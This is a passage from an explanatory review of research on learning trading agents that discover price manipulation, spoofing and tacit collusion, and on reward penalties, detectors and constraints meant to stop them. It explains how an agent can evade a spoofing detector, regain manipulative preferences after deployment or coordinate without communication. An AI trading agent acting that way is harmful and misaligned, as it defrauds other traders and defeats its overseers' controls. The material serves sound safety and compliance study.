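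Tsaknaki and colleagues studied how much experience an agent needs to find a profitable round trip. In their market, an order's permanent impact grows with its size to the power 0.1. This is much more curved than a square root, so an order for 20 lots moves the price only about 35% further than an order for one. Larger trades also incur a temporary cost. The agent sees the price, its holdings and the time, and chooses how much to buy or sell at each of 21 steps. It must finish with no holdings. It learned with a deep-learning method related to Q-learning that can choose any trade size within a range. After 500 practice episodes, it had settled on buying for 20 steps and selling everything at the last.

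Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it mainly with an optimiser that used the correct formula for impact but had to estimate the parameters from 500 or 5,000 sample orders. They also ran an optimiser with the exact parameters. They tested each strategy in 1,000 new simulations and repeated the procedure 100 times for the versions with estimated parameters. The table gives average profits in ten-thousandths of the price unit. Each p-value is the probability of an average at least that far from zero if the true profit were zero.

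| Volatility per step | Learning agent | Estimated from 500 orders | Estimated from 5,000 orders | Exact parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 5 (p = 0.001) | −1,071 | 13 | 23 (p = 0.02) |
| 0.0030 | 5 (p = 0.01) | −2,562 | 1 | 25 (p = 0.11) |
| 0.0168 | 11 (p = 0.40) | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 (p = 0.58) |

Given the same amount of data, the learning agent did far better than the optimiser. Its advantage was more in consistent results than in high profit. In the middle row, the optimiser with exact parameters earned five times as much on average as the learning agent, but its results varied so widely that the average could have been luck.

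The bottom row uses the volatility of Microsoft shares in 2018, and at that level no method made a statistically significant profit. Even if the learning agent's true average profit were the 11 in the table, it would take roughly 6,000 round trips to distinguish it statistically from zero. However, the row may overstate how much protection noise gives. Its volatility figure, 0.0168, is an estimate for a whole order lasting 0.39 of a day, but the simulation applies it at each of the 21 steps. Spreading it over the steps would give about 0.0037 per step, much closer to the middle row.

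It is less clear that the agent discovered manipulation for itself. The rules forced it to close its position, which produced the "dump". The reward as printed in the paper also isn't profit, because it is positive when the agent buys and negative when it sells. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed that sign, the agent sold for 20 steps and bought everything back at the end. An agent that took the immediate reward at each step would produce both patterns, and both can make money in a market this nonlinear. But taking the immediate reward wouldn't by itself explain why the agent traded in smaller sizes as training went on, so it had probably learned something about costs.

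Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, gave their agent a much longer horizon. The agent plays an institution with enough money to buy a quarter of a company's freely traded shares, in a market with 20,000 retail traders who tend to buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. On each of 2,000 trading days (about eight years), it decides how much to buy and how much to sell. It can do both at once, trading with itself, and in the model such wash trades are assumed to push the price up. The agent was trained by an evolutionary method, which tried many variants of its neural network and moved towards those with the best returns.

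The trained agent repeated a cycle of about 222 days. It bought for about 26 days, pushed the price up for 38 days by buying and selling at the same time, sold gradually for 130 days, and then waited about 28 days while the price returned to normal. It completed between 8 and 11 cycles and made 37.7% on average over 20 test runs, all of them profitable. Buying and holding lost 33.4%, because the price in this market drifts back towards a fixed value.

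Wash trading wasn't the source of the profit. When Zhou and colleagues removed its effect on the price, the return rose slightly, from 36.7% to 39.7%. The paper's supplement mentions a "cycle bonus" in the training reward, which would make the result much less interesting if it had caused the cycles. But when Zhou and colleagues retrained the agent on final return alone, it still produced 6 to 11 cycles, with a higher realised profit.

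To find the cause of the cycles, Zhou and colleagues reduced the market to a pair of equations. The cycles continued almost unchanged without the retail traders, and disappeared when linear impact replaced the square root. This fits Huberman and Stanzl's result, but it doesn't fully support the word "necessary" in the paper's title, because it concerns sustained cycles in the simplified equations, not the profits of an agent retrained under linear impact. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can profit without a sustained cycle, and in their simulations, agents with too little capital to sustain a cycle still made money. They also cite a model by Mastromatteo, Bouchaud and their co-authors in support of their square-root formula, although that model rules out price manipulation. Their own formula applies the square root to each day's net demand separately, and only about 1% of the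 resulting gap in price closes each day.

### When the reward itself asks for more trading

*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) compared trading agents with different rewards. All traded on recorded hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies and could be out of the market, half invested or fully invested. The "rational arbitrageur" was penalized for volatility and for frequent trading. The "herd-follower" earned a bonus for following recent price trends, and the "manipulator" earned a bonus each time it changed its position.

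The herd-followers had the most frequent periods of heavy losses, but these were short. The manipulators had the fewest such periods, and theirs lasted longest. The rational agents had the steadiest risk-adjusted returns where they traded, although one version learned not to trade two of the three coins.

None of this tests whether a reward for profit produces manipulation, because the agents traded against recorded prices that their orders could not change. The manipulator traded often because its designers rewarded it for trading. Aldridge and colleagues call the results motivating evidence, based on one training run per configuration and visual inspection of charts. The pilot suggests that a small bonus in the reward can considerably change an agent's pattern of losses, which matters to a firm that rewards its agents for trading volume.

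### Profits outside the market

An agent can have a reason to move a price even if every round trip loses money. Many contracts pay out according to a benchmark, a reference price calculated from trades in an underlying asset. Zhang (2019) notes that the volume of contracts that settle on a benchmark is often much larger than the volume of trading that sets it. Suppose an agent holds 100 contracts that each gain 1 when the benchmark rises by 1. If it can raise the benchmark by 1 through trades that lose 20, it makes a net profit of 80. This doesn't require curved impact, and a spread only reduces the gain.

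Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) simulated this case in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, four years before the studies above. They compared simple manipulative strategies with ones an agent learned through deep reinforcement learning. The other traders used "zero-intelligence" strategies, which follow a simple random rule and don't learn. The manipulator did worse in the market but gained significantly from the benchmark. The traders' combined gains from the market fell, but their total gains rose once the benchmark payout was included. Whoever held the other side of the benchmark contracts would normally bear the loss.

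The designers gave this agent its stake in the benchmark, so the result doesn't show an agent seeking out such a position. But firms do hold positions like this for ordinary reasons. If the agent's reward covers everything the firm owns, an agent that trades the underlying asset has an incentive to move the benchmark, even if nobody at the firm thought about it.

### From the simulator to the market

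The benchmark case seems the most likely of these to carry over to real markets, because it requires only that trades move the benchmark by more than they cost. Pure round trips depend on much stronger assumptions. In both July studies, a formula sets the price, and the same profitable terms remain available however often the agent uses them. In a real market, someone has to buy from the agent at the high price, and people who keep losing money that way change their quotes or leave. Manipulation through price impact alone is therefore more plausible in thinly traded assets, where fewer people are watching for it, and for agents with enough capital to move the price.

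The studies also differ enormously in how much experience the agent needs. If each of Tsaknaki and colleagues' 500 episodes lasted 0.39 of a day, the agent trained on about 195 trading days, which a firm could collect in under a year. Zhou and colleagues ran 32,000 evaluations of eight years each, or at least 256,000 simulated years. An agent can only get that much practice in a simulator, where what it learns depends on the impact formula the designers chose.

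Abbade and Costa trained agents to trade Nasdaq 100 shares, first with a flat fee of 0.1% and then with costs that rose with the size of each order. In the most extreme case, the share of its portfolio that an agent traded each day fell from 19% to 1%, and its daily trading costs fell from $200,000 to $8,000. Their results suggest that an agent trained with unrealistic costs can learn to trade in ways that make little sense outside the simulator, though the study wasn't about manipulation.

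Before training an agent, a firm can check its simulator for profitable round trips, starting with Huberman and Stanzl's condition. Without this check, the agent may learn to pump and dump in the simulator and then try it on a real exchange. It would probably lose money there, but its orders would still move the price for other traders.

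## Changing the reward to discourage manipulation

If a reward for profit can teach an agent to manipulate prices, an obvious remedy is to change the reward. Researchers call this reward shaping, but they use the term for two techniques. One adds hints that help the agent learn faster without changing which policy is best. The other reduces the reward for certain profitable behaviour so that a different policy becomes the best one. When manipulation is the most profitable strategy, only the second technique can prevent it, provided the penalty is large enough and applies to the right behaviour.

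### Hints that leave the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

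where $\gamma$ is the same discount on later rewards as in Q-learning. An agent that has to sell 10,000 shares by the close could have a potential that rises with the number sold, and would then get some feedback on each sale instead of waiting until the end of the day.

Over a whole episode of $T$ steps, almost all of these extra rewards cancel out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

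Each potential in the middle of the episode appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. This term depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves the policies' ranking the same.

Suppose an honest strategy earns a reward of 40 and spoofing earns 100. A designer who wants to discourage spoofing gives a potential of −50 to any state in which the agent has large orders it is likely to cancel, and zero to all other states. With $\gamma = 1$, the agent loses 50 when it places the orders and gets 50 back when it cancels them, so spoofing still earns 100.

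Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) explain the condition in terms of cycles. An agent that returns to an earlier state should not have gained any extra reward along the way, or it may keep repeating the cycle. This happened in a 1998 experiment, in which an agent meant to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in a loop to keep collecting a bonus. A trading firm could make the same mistake with a bonus for posting orders near the best price. The firm would intend the bonus to encourage honest market making, but an agent could collect it by posting and cancelling orders all day.

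Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, no other form of extra reward guarantees that the best policy stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result by describing every change to a reward that preserves the best policies. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that a Q-learning agent given the hints makes the same updates as one without them that starts with different values in its table, so the hints do little in the long run.

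If training is short, an agent that starts with high estimates of the reward from honest trading may not discover spoofing before training ends. But this protection is accidental, and it weakens as the agent gains experience.

### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty is meant to make manipulation less profitable than honest trading, so it must be larger when manipulation is caught less often. Suppose manipulation earns 100, the trader keeps the money even if caught, and the chance of detection is 5%. The fine must be more than 2,000 for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. If the trader could have earned 40 honestly, manipulation earns only 60 more, and any fine above 1,200 is enough to make honest trading the better choice.

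A designer has an advantage over a regulator because a simulator records everything the agent does. If the designer can penalise every manipulative episode, the penalty only has to exceed 60.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models this favourable case. Its trader is building up holdings of two futures contracts in a rising market, and sometimes can't find a seller for one of them. The model has eight states apart from the target. In each state the trader can buy or sell either contract, with or without spoofing, or do nothing. The reward is −1 for an ordinary move and +1 for reaching the target. From one state, the trader needs four steps to get round the missing seller honestly, but only two if it attracts a seller by spoofing.

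With no fines, spoofing was among the best actions in most states. When Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the cost of every manipulative action to as much as 4.53, only honest actions remained optimal. They also tried making manipulation succeed only 50% or 10% of the time, but spoofing remained optimal in some states.

They obtained a similar result for pinging, in which a fast trader places orders inside the spread and cancels them almost immediately to find out whether someone has a large hidden order. Because pinging is not considered illegal, they raised its transaction costs instead of adding a fine. At costs of up to 4.91, pinging was no longer optimal.

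Martínez-Miranda and colleagues calculated the best policy from a complete description of the market, rather than having an agent learn by trial and error. In their model, every manipulative action was labelled and always penalised. A regulator who caught one spoofer in twenty would have to make the penalty twenty times as large to get the same effect. Orders in a real market aren't labelled, so a designer has to find another way to decide which behaviour to penalise.

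### Training an agent not to spoof

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained a detector to supply the missing label, then used its output to correct a trading agent. He wanted to know whether an agent could learn to spoof without anyone intending it, and whether this correction would stop it.

The experiment took place in an open-source market simulator with 1,010 other traders. Of these, 500 sent random bids and offers around a private valuation, and 500 traded on the difference between the market price and their own valuation. The other ten were high-frequency traders that used the order book to predict the next price movement, so a misleading order could distort their predictions.

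Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand. It bought shares, displayed bids that were not meant to be filled, sold its shares once others had pushed up the price, and cancelled the bids. He simulated 1,160 days with various settings, including an honest mode, and recorded every trader's orders and cancellations. He then cut the records into sequences of 20 actions and labelled a sequence as spoofing if it came from the spoofing program outside its honest mode. This gave about 2.6 million sequences, 3.2% of them spoofing.

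Byrd then trained a neural network to tell the two kinds apart. This detector, $\Theta$, takes the last 20 actions and returns a number between 0 and 1, called its activation, which is higher the more the sequence looks like spoofing. On the 20% of the data that he had held back, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one of roughly 17,000 spoofing sequences. Its input for each action was only the type (order or cancellation) and the side (buy or sell), without prices or quantities.

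Next, Byrd replaced the spoofing program with a series of other agents. Two followed fixed policies, one honest and one manipulative, which confirmed that both approaches could make money. The rest used Q-learning, with the market represented by a handful of true-or-false conditions, such as whether the agent held shares or had unfilled orders. Their reward was the profit or loss on each completed position, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. Each learning agent trained for ten simulated days and was then tested for ten more, and Byrd repeated this ten times.

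One Q-learning agent could only buy at the current price, sell, or wait. It learned to make a modest profit and produced practically no activation in the detector. The unconstrained agent could also place, refresh and cancel bids below the market price. Its reward included nothing about spoofing, but it learned to spoof and made far more money.

Byrd corrected this agent in two ways. In the first version, he reduced the reward $r$ for closing a profitable position according to the detector's activation:

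$$r' = r \times (1 - \Theta)$$

The agent gets nothing for the trade if the detector classifies the recent sequence as spoofing with certainty, and the full profit if the detector finds no sign of spoofing.

The other version, called action reranking, left the reward alone and changed how the agent chose. Byrd's agents picked each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's estimated value, so better actions were more likely but others still got a chance. With reranking, the agent adds each possible action to its recent history, asks the detector about the result, and uses the answer to scale down the value:

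$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)\,[1-\Theta(a)]}}{\sum_{j} e^{Q(s,j)\,[1-\Theta(j)]}}$$

Here $\Theta(a)$ is the detector's activation for the history with action $a$ added.

The table gives average daily results. Byrd reports the order-book trader closest to the exchange separately, so the last column covers the other nine.

| Agent | Profit | Mean detector activation | Loss per order-book trader |
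|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest policy | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
| Fixed spoofing policy | $48,627 | 0.842 | $158,853 |
| Q-learning, unable to cancel | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Q-learning, unconstrained | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Q-learning, shaped reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| Q-learning, action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

Both corrections cut the detector's activation by at least 90%, and the corrected agents made about a third of the unconstrained agent's profit. They also had none of its rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thought had occurred when other traders filled the bids it meant to cancel. He concluded that the corrected agents had learned to make good profits without spoofing.

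The unconstrained agent's profit varied a lot with the size of its displayed bids. The table shows its profit with bids of 2,500 shares, but it earned $120,997 with bids of 1,500 shares and only $23,644 with bids of 750. The proportion of profit that the corrections preserve therefore depends heavily on which version is used for comparison.

Byrd's agent had to discover more for itself than Martínez-Miranda and colleagues' trader did, because no single action was labelled as spoofing and it had to put together a sequence of actions. But it had much the same actions available as Byrd's hand-written spoofing program, and he had checked beforehand that spoofing with them was profitable. An agent with a wider choice of actions might take longer to find the sequence, or might find a different one.

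### What the two formulas reward

The shaped reward can make spoofing worthless, but it can't make the agent lose by it. In the earlier example, where honest trading earns 40 and spoofing earns 100, spoofing remains more attractive until

$$100 \times (1 - \Theta) = 40$$

which gives $\Theta = 0.6$. At an activation of 0.5, the agent still gets 50 for spoofing and has no reason to stop. At 0.7 it gets 30 and does better by trading honestly.

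The threshold is higher when spoofing is much more profitable than honest trading, as it was in Byrd's market. His fixed spoofing policy earned 94 times as much as his fixed honest policy, which puts the threshold at about 0.99. The detector's mean activation for the spoofing policy was only 0.842. If the activation had been 0.842 at every sale, the policy's shaped reward would have been about $7,700 a day, or 15 times the honest profit. Only the activation at the moment of sale affects the shaped reward, however, and it may well have been closer to 1 than the daily average was. Still, a detector can classify almost every case correctly and leave spoofing with a higher reward than honest trading.

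A fixed penalty avoids this problem. If the designer subtracts $c \times \Theta$ from the reward, a large enough $c$ makes spoofing a net loss even when the detector's activation is low. But it also makes honest trades unprofitable when they slightly activate the detector.

Byrd sensibly reduced only the rewards for profitable positions. Multiplying a loss by $1 - \Theta$ would shrink it, reducing the agent's penalty for a losing trade that looked like spoofing. The reranking formula lacks this safeguard because it multiplies both positive and negative values by $1 - \Theta$.

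For example, suppose the agent is choosing between two actions it values equally. The detector's activation is 0 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so the formula multiplies the second action's value by 0.2.

| Value of both actions | Honest action after reranking | Suspect action after reranking | Probability of the suspect action |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | +5 | +1 | 1.8% |
| −5 | −5 | −1 | 98.2% |

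When the values are negative, the correction pushes the agent towards the behaviour it is meant to prevent. The correction is also flawed when the values are positive. An action with an activation of 1, which means it is certain to be spoofing, gets an adjusted value of zero, but the agent can still choose it because $e^0$ is 1. If the only alternative is an honest action worth 2, the agent spoofs 12% of the time.

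Negative values can occur because every message to the exchange costs the agent something, and because it sometimes sells at a loss. Byrd doesn't report how often they occurred. The low activation of the reranked agent suggests that they were not a serious problem in his market, where most situations probably led to a profit eventually. They could matter more when an agent expects to lose money for a while, as in a crash. A simple fix would be to multiply $e^Q$ instead of $Q$ by $1 - \Theta$. In the example with two values of −5, the suspect action would then have a probability of 17%, and an action with an activation of 1 would have a probability of zero.

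### Whether the agent had stopped spoofing

Byrd measured his success with the same detector he had used to correct the agent. He acknowledges that he equates spoofing with a high activation, and that his method can only inhibit what the detector recognises. A low activation after training could therefore mean either that the agent stopped misleading other traders or that it found something profitable that the detector doesn't flag. Nandi and colleagues make a similar point about their simulated trading controls. When a control and the measure of its success rely on the same rule, an absence of alerts doesn't show that the agent complies.

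The other traders' losses give some independent evidence, which is not entirely reassuring. With the shaped reward in place, each of the nine order-book traders, whom spoofing harms most, lost about $86,000 a day. That was 11% of what they lost to the unconstrained agent, but more than half of what they lost to the fixed spoofing policy, and nearly 50 times as much as when the agent could not place and cancel bids. Some spoofing may have remained, or the corrected agents may have been placing honest bids that happened to mislead traders who relied on the order book, since bids below the market price can do that whatever their purpose.

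An average activation of 0.072 could come from an agent whose every sequence looks slightly suspicious, or from one that spoofs blatantly 7% of the time and is honest otherwise. The share of sequences above some threshold would help to distinguish these very different results.

A better test, which doesn't need the detector, would be to run the same strategy in two versions of a simulated market, as Nandi and colleagues do, and compare its final wealth. Prices respond to displayed orders in one version but not in the other. If a supposedly corrected agent earned most of its money only when prices responded to its orders, that would be a reason to look more closely. But an honest strategy can also benefit from the price response. In one setting, a patient market maker gained more from it than any of the manipulative strategies Nandi and colleagues' searches had found.

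### Errors that the agent inherits

Byrd's detector was given an easy task, because all its examples of spoofing came from one program and his list of traders includes no ordinary market maker that keeps orders on both sides of the book and constantly replaces them. The detector succeeded without using prices or quantities, which suggests that it may have learned patterns specific to that program more than the features that make spoofing deceptive. It would also do little to detect the round trips described earlier, which exploit price impact through real purchases and sales.

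Honest behaviour would be harder to recognise in a market with more varied traders. Nandi and colleagues trained a different detector, which caught all 2,400 manipulative episodes in their test but also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a large, honest market maker.

False alarms limit how large a penalty can be. Let $g$ be the gain from manipulation and $h$ the honest gain. The detector flags manipulation with probability $d$ and honest trading with probability $f$, and the agent pays a penalty $F$ whenever it is flagged. The agent prefers honesty to manipulation if

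$$h - fF > g - dF, \quad\text{or}\quad F > \frac{g-h}{d-f}$$

and it prefers honest trading to not trading at all if $F < h/f$. With gains of 100 and 40, a detector that always catches manipulation and flags 15% of honest sessions leaves plenty of room. Any penalty between about 71 and 267 works.

If the two limits cross, no penalty works, and the agent will either manipulate or stop trading. This happens when

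$$\frac{f}{d} \geq \frac{h}{g}$$

With the same gains, the false-alarm rate must stay below 40% of the detection rate. But if honest trading earned only about 1% as much as manipulation, as with Byrd's two fixed policies, the false-alarm rate would have to stay below about 1% of the detection rate. Penalties based on a detector are therefore least useful when manipulation is most profitable relative to honest trading. Byrd's detector easily met the roughly 1% limit on his own data, but a detector that flagged 15% of honest sessions would miss it by a wide margin.

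Byrd recommends using several detectors together, so that an agent can't exploit what any one of them misses. This should raise the detection rate, but it can also raise the false-alarm rate. When Nandi and colleagues combined their detectors, they flagged 23 of the honest market maker's sessions, up from 15, and caught no more manipulation. An agent can also adapt to the detectors it trains against, so a firm has to keep testing and updating them.

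### What happens when the agent keeps learning

A shaped reward exists only during training. The market pays the agent's owner the full profit, and if the agent goes on learning from that profit, its preference for manipulation may return. Suppose a Q-learning agent finishes training with an estimated value of 40 for honest trading and 20 for spoofing. After deployment, it occasionally tries spoofing at random and earns 100 each time. If each attempt moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the new result, the estimate for spoofing rises to 28, then 35.2, then 41.7, so the agent prefers spoofing after three attempts.

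A neural network may need more or fewer attempts, and it can forget its training in market rules, as Hall warned. The firm can prevent the first problem by keeping the detector in the reward for as long as the agent keeps learning, or by freezing the policy before deployment. But a frozen policy can't adapt to a changing market, and adapting is one of the main reasons to use a learning agent.

Action reranking has a different weakness. The agent learns the value of each action from unreduced profits, and the detector intervenes only when the agent chooses an action. If an engineer switched off the detector, perhaps to make the system faster, the agent would immediately act on those learned values, which may still favour spoofing. Byrd's results don't include a test of either version with the detector removed.

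### Setting a limit instead of a price

A penalty puts a price on breaking a rule, and the designer has to guess the right price. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit instead. The agent receives a cost $C$ alongside its reward $R$, and training looks for the policy with

$$\text{the highest } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \leq b$$

where $b$ is the largest average cost that the designer will accept. One common method subtracts $\lambda C$ from the reward and adjusts $\lambda$ as training goes on. It raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

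This example uses the same gains of 40 and 100, a cost of 1 for each spoofing episode, and a limit of 0.05. The penalty starts at zero and changes after each episode by ten times the difference between that episode's cost and the limit. The agent spoofs at first, and each spoofing episode raises the penalty by 9.5. After seven episodes the penalty is 66.5, more than the 60 that spoofing adds, so the agent stops spoofing. Each episode without spoofing then lowers the penalty by 0.5. Once the penalty drops below 60, the agent spoofs again, and from then on it spoofs once in every 20 episodes.

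A limit on average cost allows the agent to manipulate up to that limit and still satisfy the constraint. Setting the limit at zero removes this allowance, but then every false alarm raises the penalty and nothing ever lowers it, until the agent stops trading. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026) notes that some existing methods let the penalty swing up and down and are slow to meet the constraint, and that another, which updates the policy in small, controlled steps, has trouble when the cost signal is noisy, as a spoofing detector's output would be.

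Constraints work better when a program can check the rule exactly. In *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026) trained agents to divide a portfolio among ten funds that hold shares, bonds or commodities. Six rules limited the portfolio's concentration and its holdings of each asset type, and the limits changed depending on whether the market was rising, falling or in crisis. The agents trained on data up to 2020 and were tested on prices from January 2021 to May 2026.

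| Method | Days in breach of a rule | Total return |
|---|---|---|
| Learning with no constraint | 96–98% | 92–116% |
| Penalty in the reward | 33.4% | 58.7% |
| Separate rule-based term in training | 4.8% | 39.8% |
| Simple program that applies the limits | 0% | 58.1% |

The penalty had limited success because shares did well in this period, so an agent that held too many of them often earned enough to outweigh it. The more successful method kept the rules out of the reward. At each training step, it drew eight sample portfolios from the agent's current policy, estimated how likely they were to satisfy the rules, and adjusted the policy to raise that probability. This calculation didn't include profits on later days.

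The comparison slightly favours the new method because Yıldız and colleagues tried six strengths of the rule-based term but only one size of penalty. A larger penalty might have prevented more breaches. Even the better agent broke a rule on about a quarter of the crisis days, when the limits presumably mattered most. A program that didn't learn at all had the best result. It looked up the current limits, moved an equally divided portfolio just far enough to meet them, and earned more than the agent trained with the rule-based term. Yıldız and colleagues think that a real deployment needs a check on each trade as well as training.

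Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, reached the same conclusion for an agent that sells a large holding across several exchanges. They penalised the agent in training for exceeding limits on volume and price, but relied on a separate filter to guarantee that no order breaking those limits reached the market. They report no violations. However, the agent could not have broken one of their three rules, a ban on trading with itself, because it could only sell, and none of the rules covered spoofing.

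*Tail-Safe Hedging* (2025) describes a safety layer for agents that hedge financial risks. The layer enforces constraints that it can calculate reliably, and marks those it can only approximate as "monitor-only", with alerts but no guarantee. A rule against spoofing would belong in the monitored group, because spoofing depends on a sequence of orders and the reason for them, whereas a portfolio limit can be checked with arithmetic.

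Byrd's experiment still seems to be the main direct evidence that training can reduce spoofing. In November 2026, Nandi and colleagues surveyed related work and cited the experiment, along with studies of how manipulators and detectors adapt to each other, but cited no replication. Tsaknaki and colleagues showed that an agent could learn profitable round trips, but did not try to train it to avoid them. Byrd has since worked on supervision from outside the trading agent, co-writing *The Agentic Regulator*, which proposes that regulators use AI agents of their own.

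## What happens when many agents learn in the same market

An agent can pass every test described so far and still help to damage a market. Suppose two trading agents know that an asset is about to gain value, and each buys three lots instead of the four it would buy if they were competing. Neither agent cancels an order, trades with itself or pumps up the price. But if both hold back every time, they earn more than they would by competing, and the price reflects less of what they know. Testing either agent alone would not reveal the problem, because the agent would just look cautious.

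In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum on central banking, Goldstein argues that testing each algorithm in isolation is not enough. A learning agent adapts to its environment, which includes other learning agents.

### How two traders gain by holding back

Take an asset that is usually worth 100. Two agents learn that it will be worth 112 at the end of the day, and nobody else knows. Each lot they buy raises the price by 1, and both pay the final price.

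| A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 108 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 106 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 107 | 20 | 15 |

If each agent maximises its own profit on this one trade, both buy four lots, because neither can then gain by changing its order. A cartel would have each agent buy three. But when B buys three, A can earn 20 by buying a fourth lot, and B's profit drops to 15. Human cartels usually have to communicate to stop members from doing this. Tacit coordination, or tacit collusion, means keeping joint profits high without communication or agreement.

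Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, measure it with a score:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agents' average profit, $\pi_N$ is the competitive profit and $\pi_M$ is the profit of a perfect cartel. A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. If the two agents each buy 3.5 lots, they earn 17.5 each, and the score is $(17.5-16)/(18-16) = 0.75$. The score is high even though their profit is only 9% above the competitive level, because a perfect cartel would add just 12.5%.

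### The simulated market

Dou and colleagues put two Q-learning agents into a market with three other types of participant:

- Noise traders send random orders, as people do when they need cash.
- Some investors ignore news. They buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above.
- A market maker sees the combined orders of the agents and noise traders, but not who sent them. It sets a price that balances the cost of holding inventory against the cost of mispricing the asset.

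The agents trade a new asset each period, which could be an option on its last day. Each agent observes what the new asset will be worth and the value and price of the previous one. It then picks one of 15 order sizes, from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one. Its reward is its own profit. Dou and colleagues ran each version of the market 1,000 times and continued each run until neither agent's strategy had changed for a million periods.

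When there was little noise and many investors ignored news, the agents scored about 0.75 and earned about 10% more than competing traders would. The score fell as noise increased, then rose again when noise was very high.

The score alone is weak evidence of coordination. In the worked example, the same menu would run from 2.9 to 4.1 lots, and agents choosing from it at random would already score about 0.68. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on how the trained agents react.

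### Punishment through the price

When there is little noise, the last price shows how much the agents bought. If an asset worth 112 sold for 106, the agents bought six lots in total. If it sold for 107, one of them probably bought an extra lot.

The agents learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price movement and aggressively after a large one. Together these habits deter cheating. In the example, A gains 2 by buying a fourth lot. If both agents then buy four lots in each of the next two periods, A loses 2 each time, so it loses more than it gained by cheating.

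Dou and colleagues tested this by forcing one trained agent to trade more aggressively for one period. It earned more and the other agent earned less. In the next period both traded aggressively, and both earned less than usual. The effect continued into a second period but was much weaker.

Dou and colleagues also left the agents alone and moved the price with an unexpected noise order. An order equal to 0.25% of an agent's usual order had no effect on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off similarly aggressive trading, as expected if the agents respond once the price crosses a threshold. When they removed the last price from what the agents could observe, the score dropped to zero. This is strong evidence that the higher profit depended on the agents' reactions to past prices.

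The agents reached this pattern without reasoning about each other. Early in training, aggressive orders looked best because they do well against an opponent that trades at random. As random choices became rarer, both agents traded aggressively, and their estimates of the value of doing so fell. They still tried other orders occasionally, and found that cautious ones earned more after moderate price movements. Cautious orders also kept the next price movement moderate, so the pattern reinforced itself.

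### Mistakes that nobody corrects

When there is a lot of noise, an agent can infer little from the last price about what the other agent did, so punishment can't work. The agents still earned more than the competitive profit because they had wrongly learned to avoid aggressive orders.

In the example, suppose B buys three lots. A earns 20 on average from buying four and 18 from buying three. After a run of bad luck, A's estimate for four lots falls to 17, so it switches to three. It then rarely tries four, so the estimate stays too low. Good luck doesn't have the same lasting effect. If it raised the estimate for four lots to 23, A would keep buying four, and further results would bring the estimate back to 20. Larger orders gain and lose more from noise, so they are the most likely to be wrongly abandoned. Dou and colleagues call this "over-pruning".

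They again forced one agent to trade aggressively for a period. It earned more at the other agent's expense, but this time the other agent did not punish it. The first agent returned to its smaller order in the next period.

Over-pruning seems easier for ordinary competition to remove than price-triggered punishment. A firm would first have to notice that its agent was over-pruning, but it could then retrain the agent to trade more and keep the extra profit, at least until its rivals did the same. Under price-triggered punishment, a firm that retrained its agent this way would lose money.

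Dou and colleagues see over-pruning as a general feature of reinforcement learning and found it across a range of training settings. In their main settings, agents tried each order size about 1.3 million times on average through random exploration alone. But they gave every new result a fixed weight of 1%, so a run of bad luck could still lower a well-tested estimate. A smaller weight reduces the bias but slows training. Regulators could worsen the outcome by limiting what agents remember, because this might prevent price-triggered punishment but increase over-pruning.

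### Who pays

When the two agents in the example buy 3.5 lots each instead of four, the price stops at 107 instead of 108, further from the true value of 112. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by dividing the variance of the informed agents' orders by that of the noise traders' orders. Cutting the agents' total from eight lots to seven lowers this measure by 23%. In the simulations, higher scores went with less informative prices, larger pricing errors and lower liquidity (the market absorbed random orders less easily) under both price-triggered punishment and over-pruning.

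In the low-noise market, each agent earned about 54 per period, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108 in total. Most of this loss came from trading against better-informed agents. If the agents' profit was 10% above the competitive level, competing agents would still have taken about 98 of the 108. In the noisier market, the agents earned the same, but 20 of the 108 came from noise traders.

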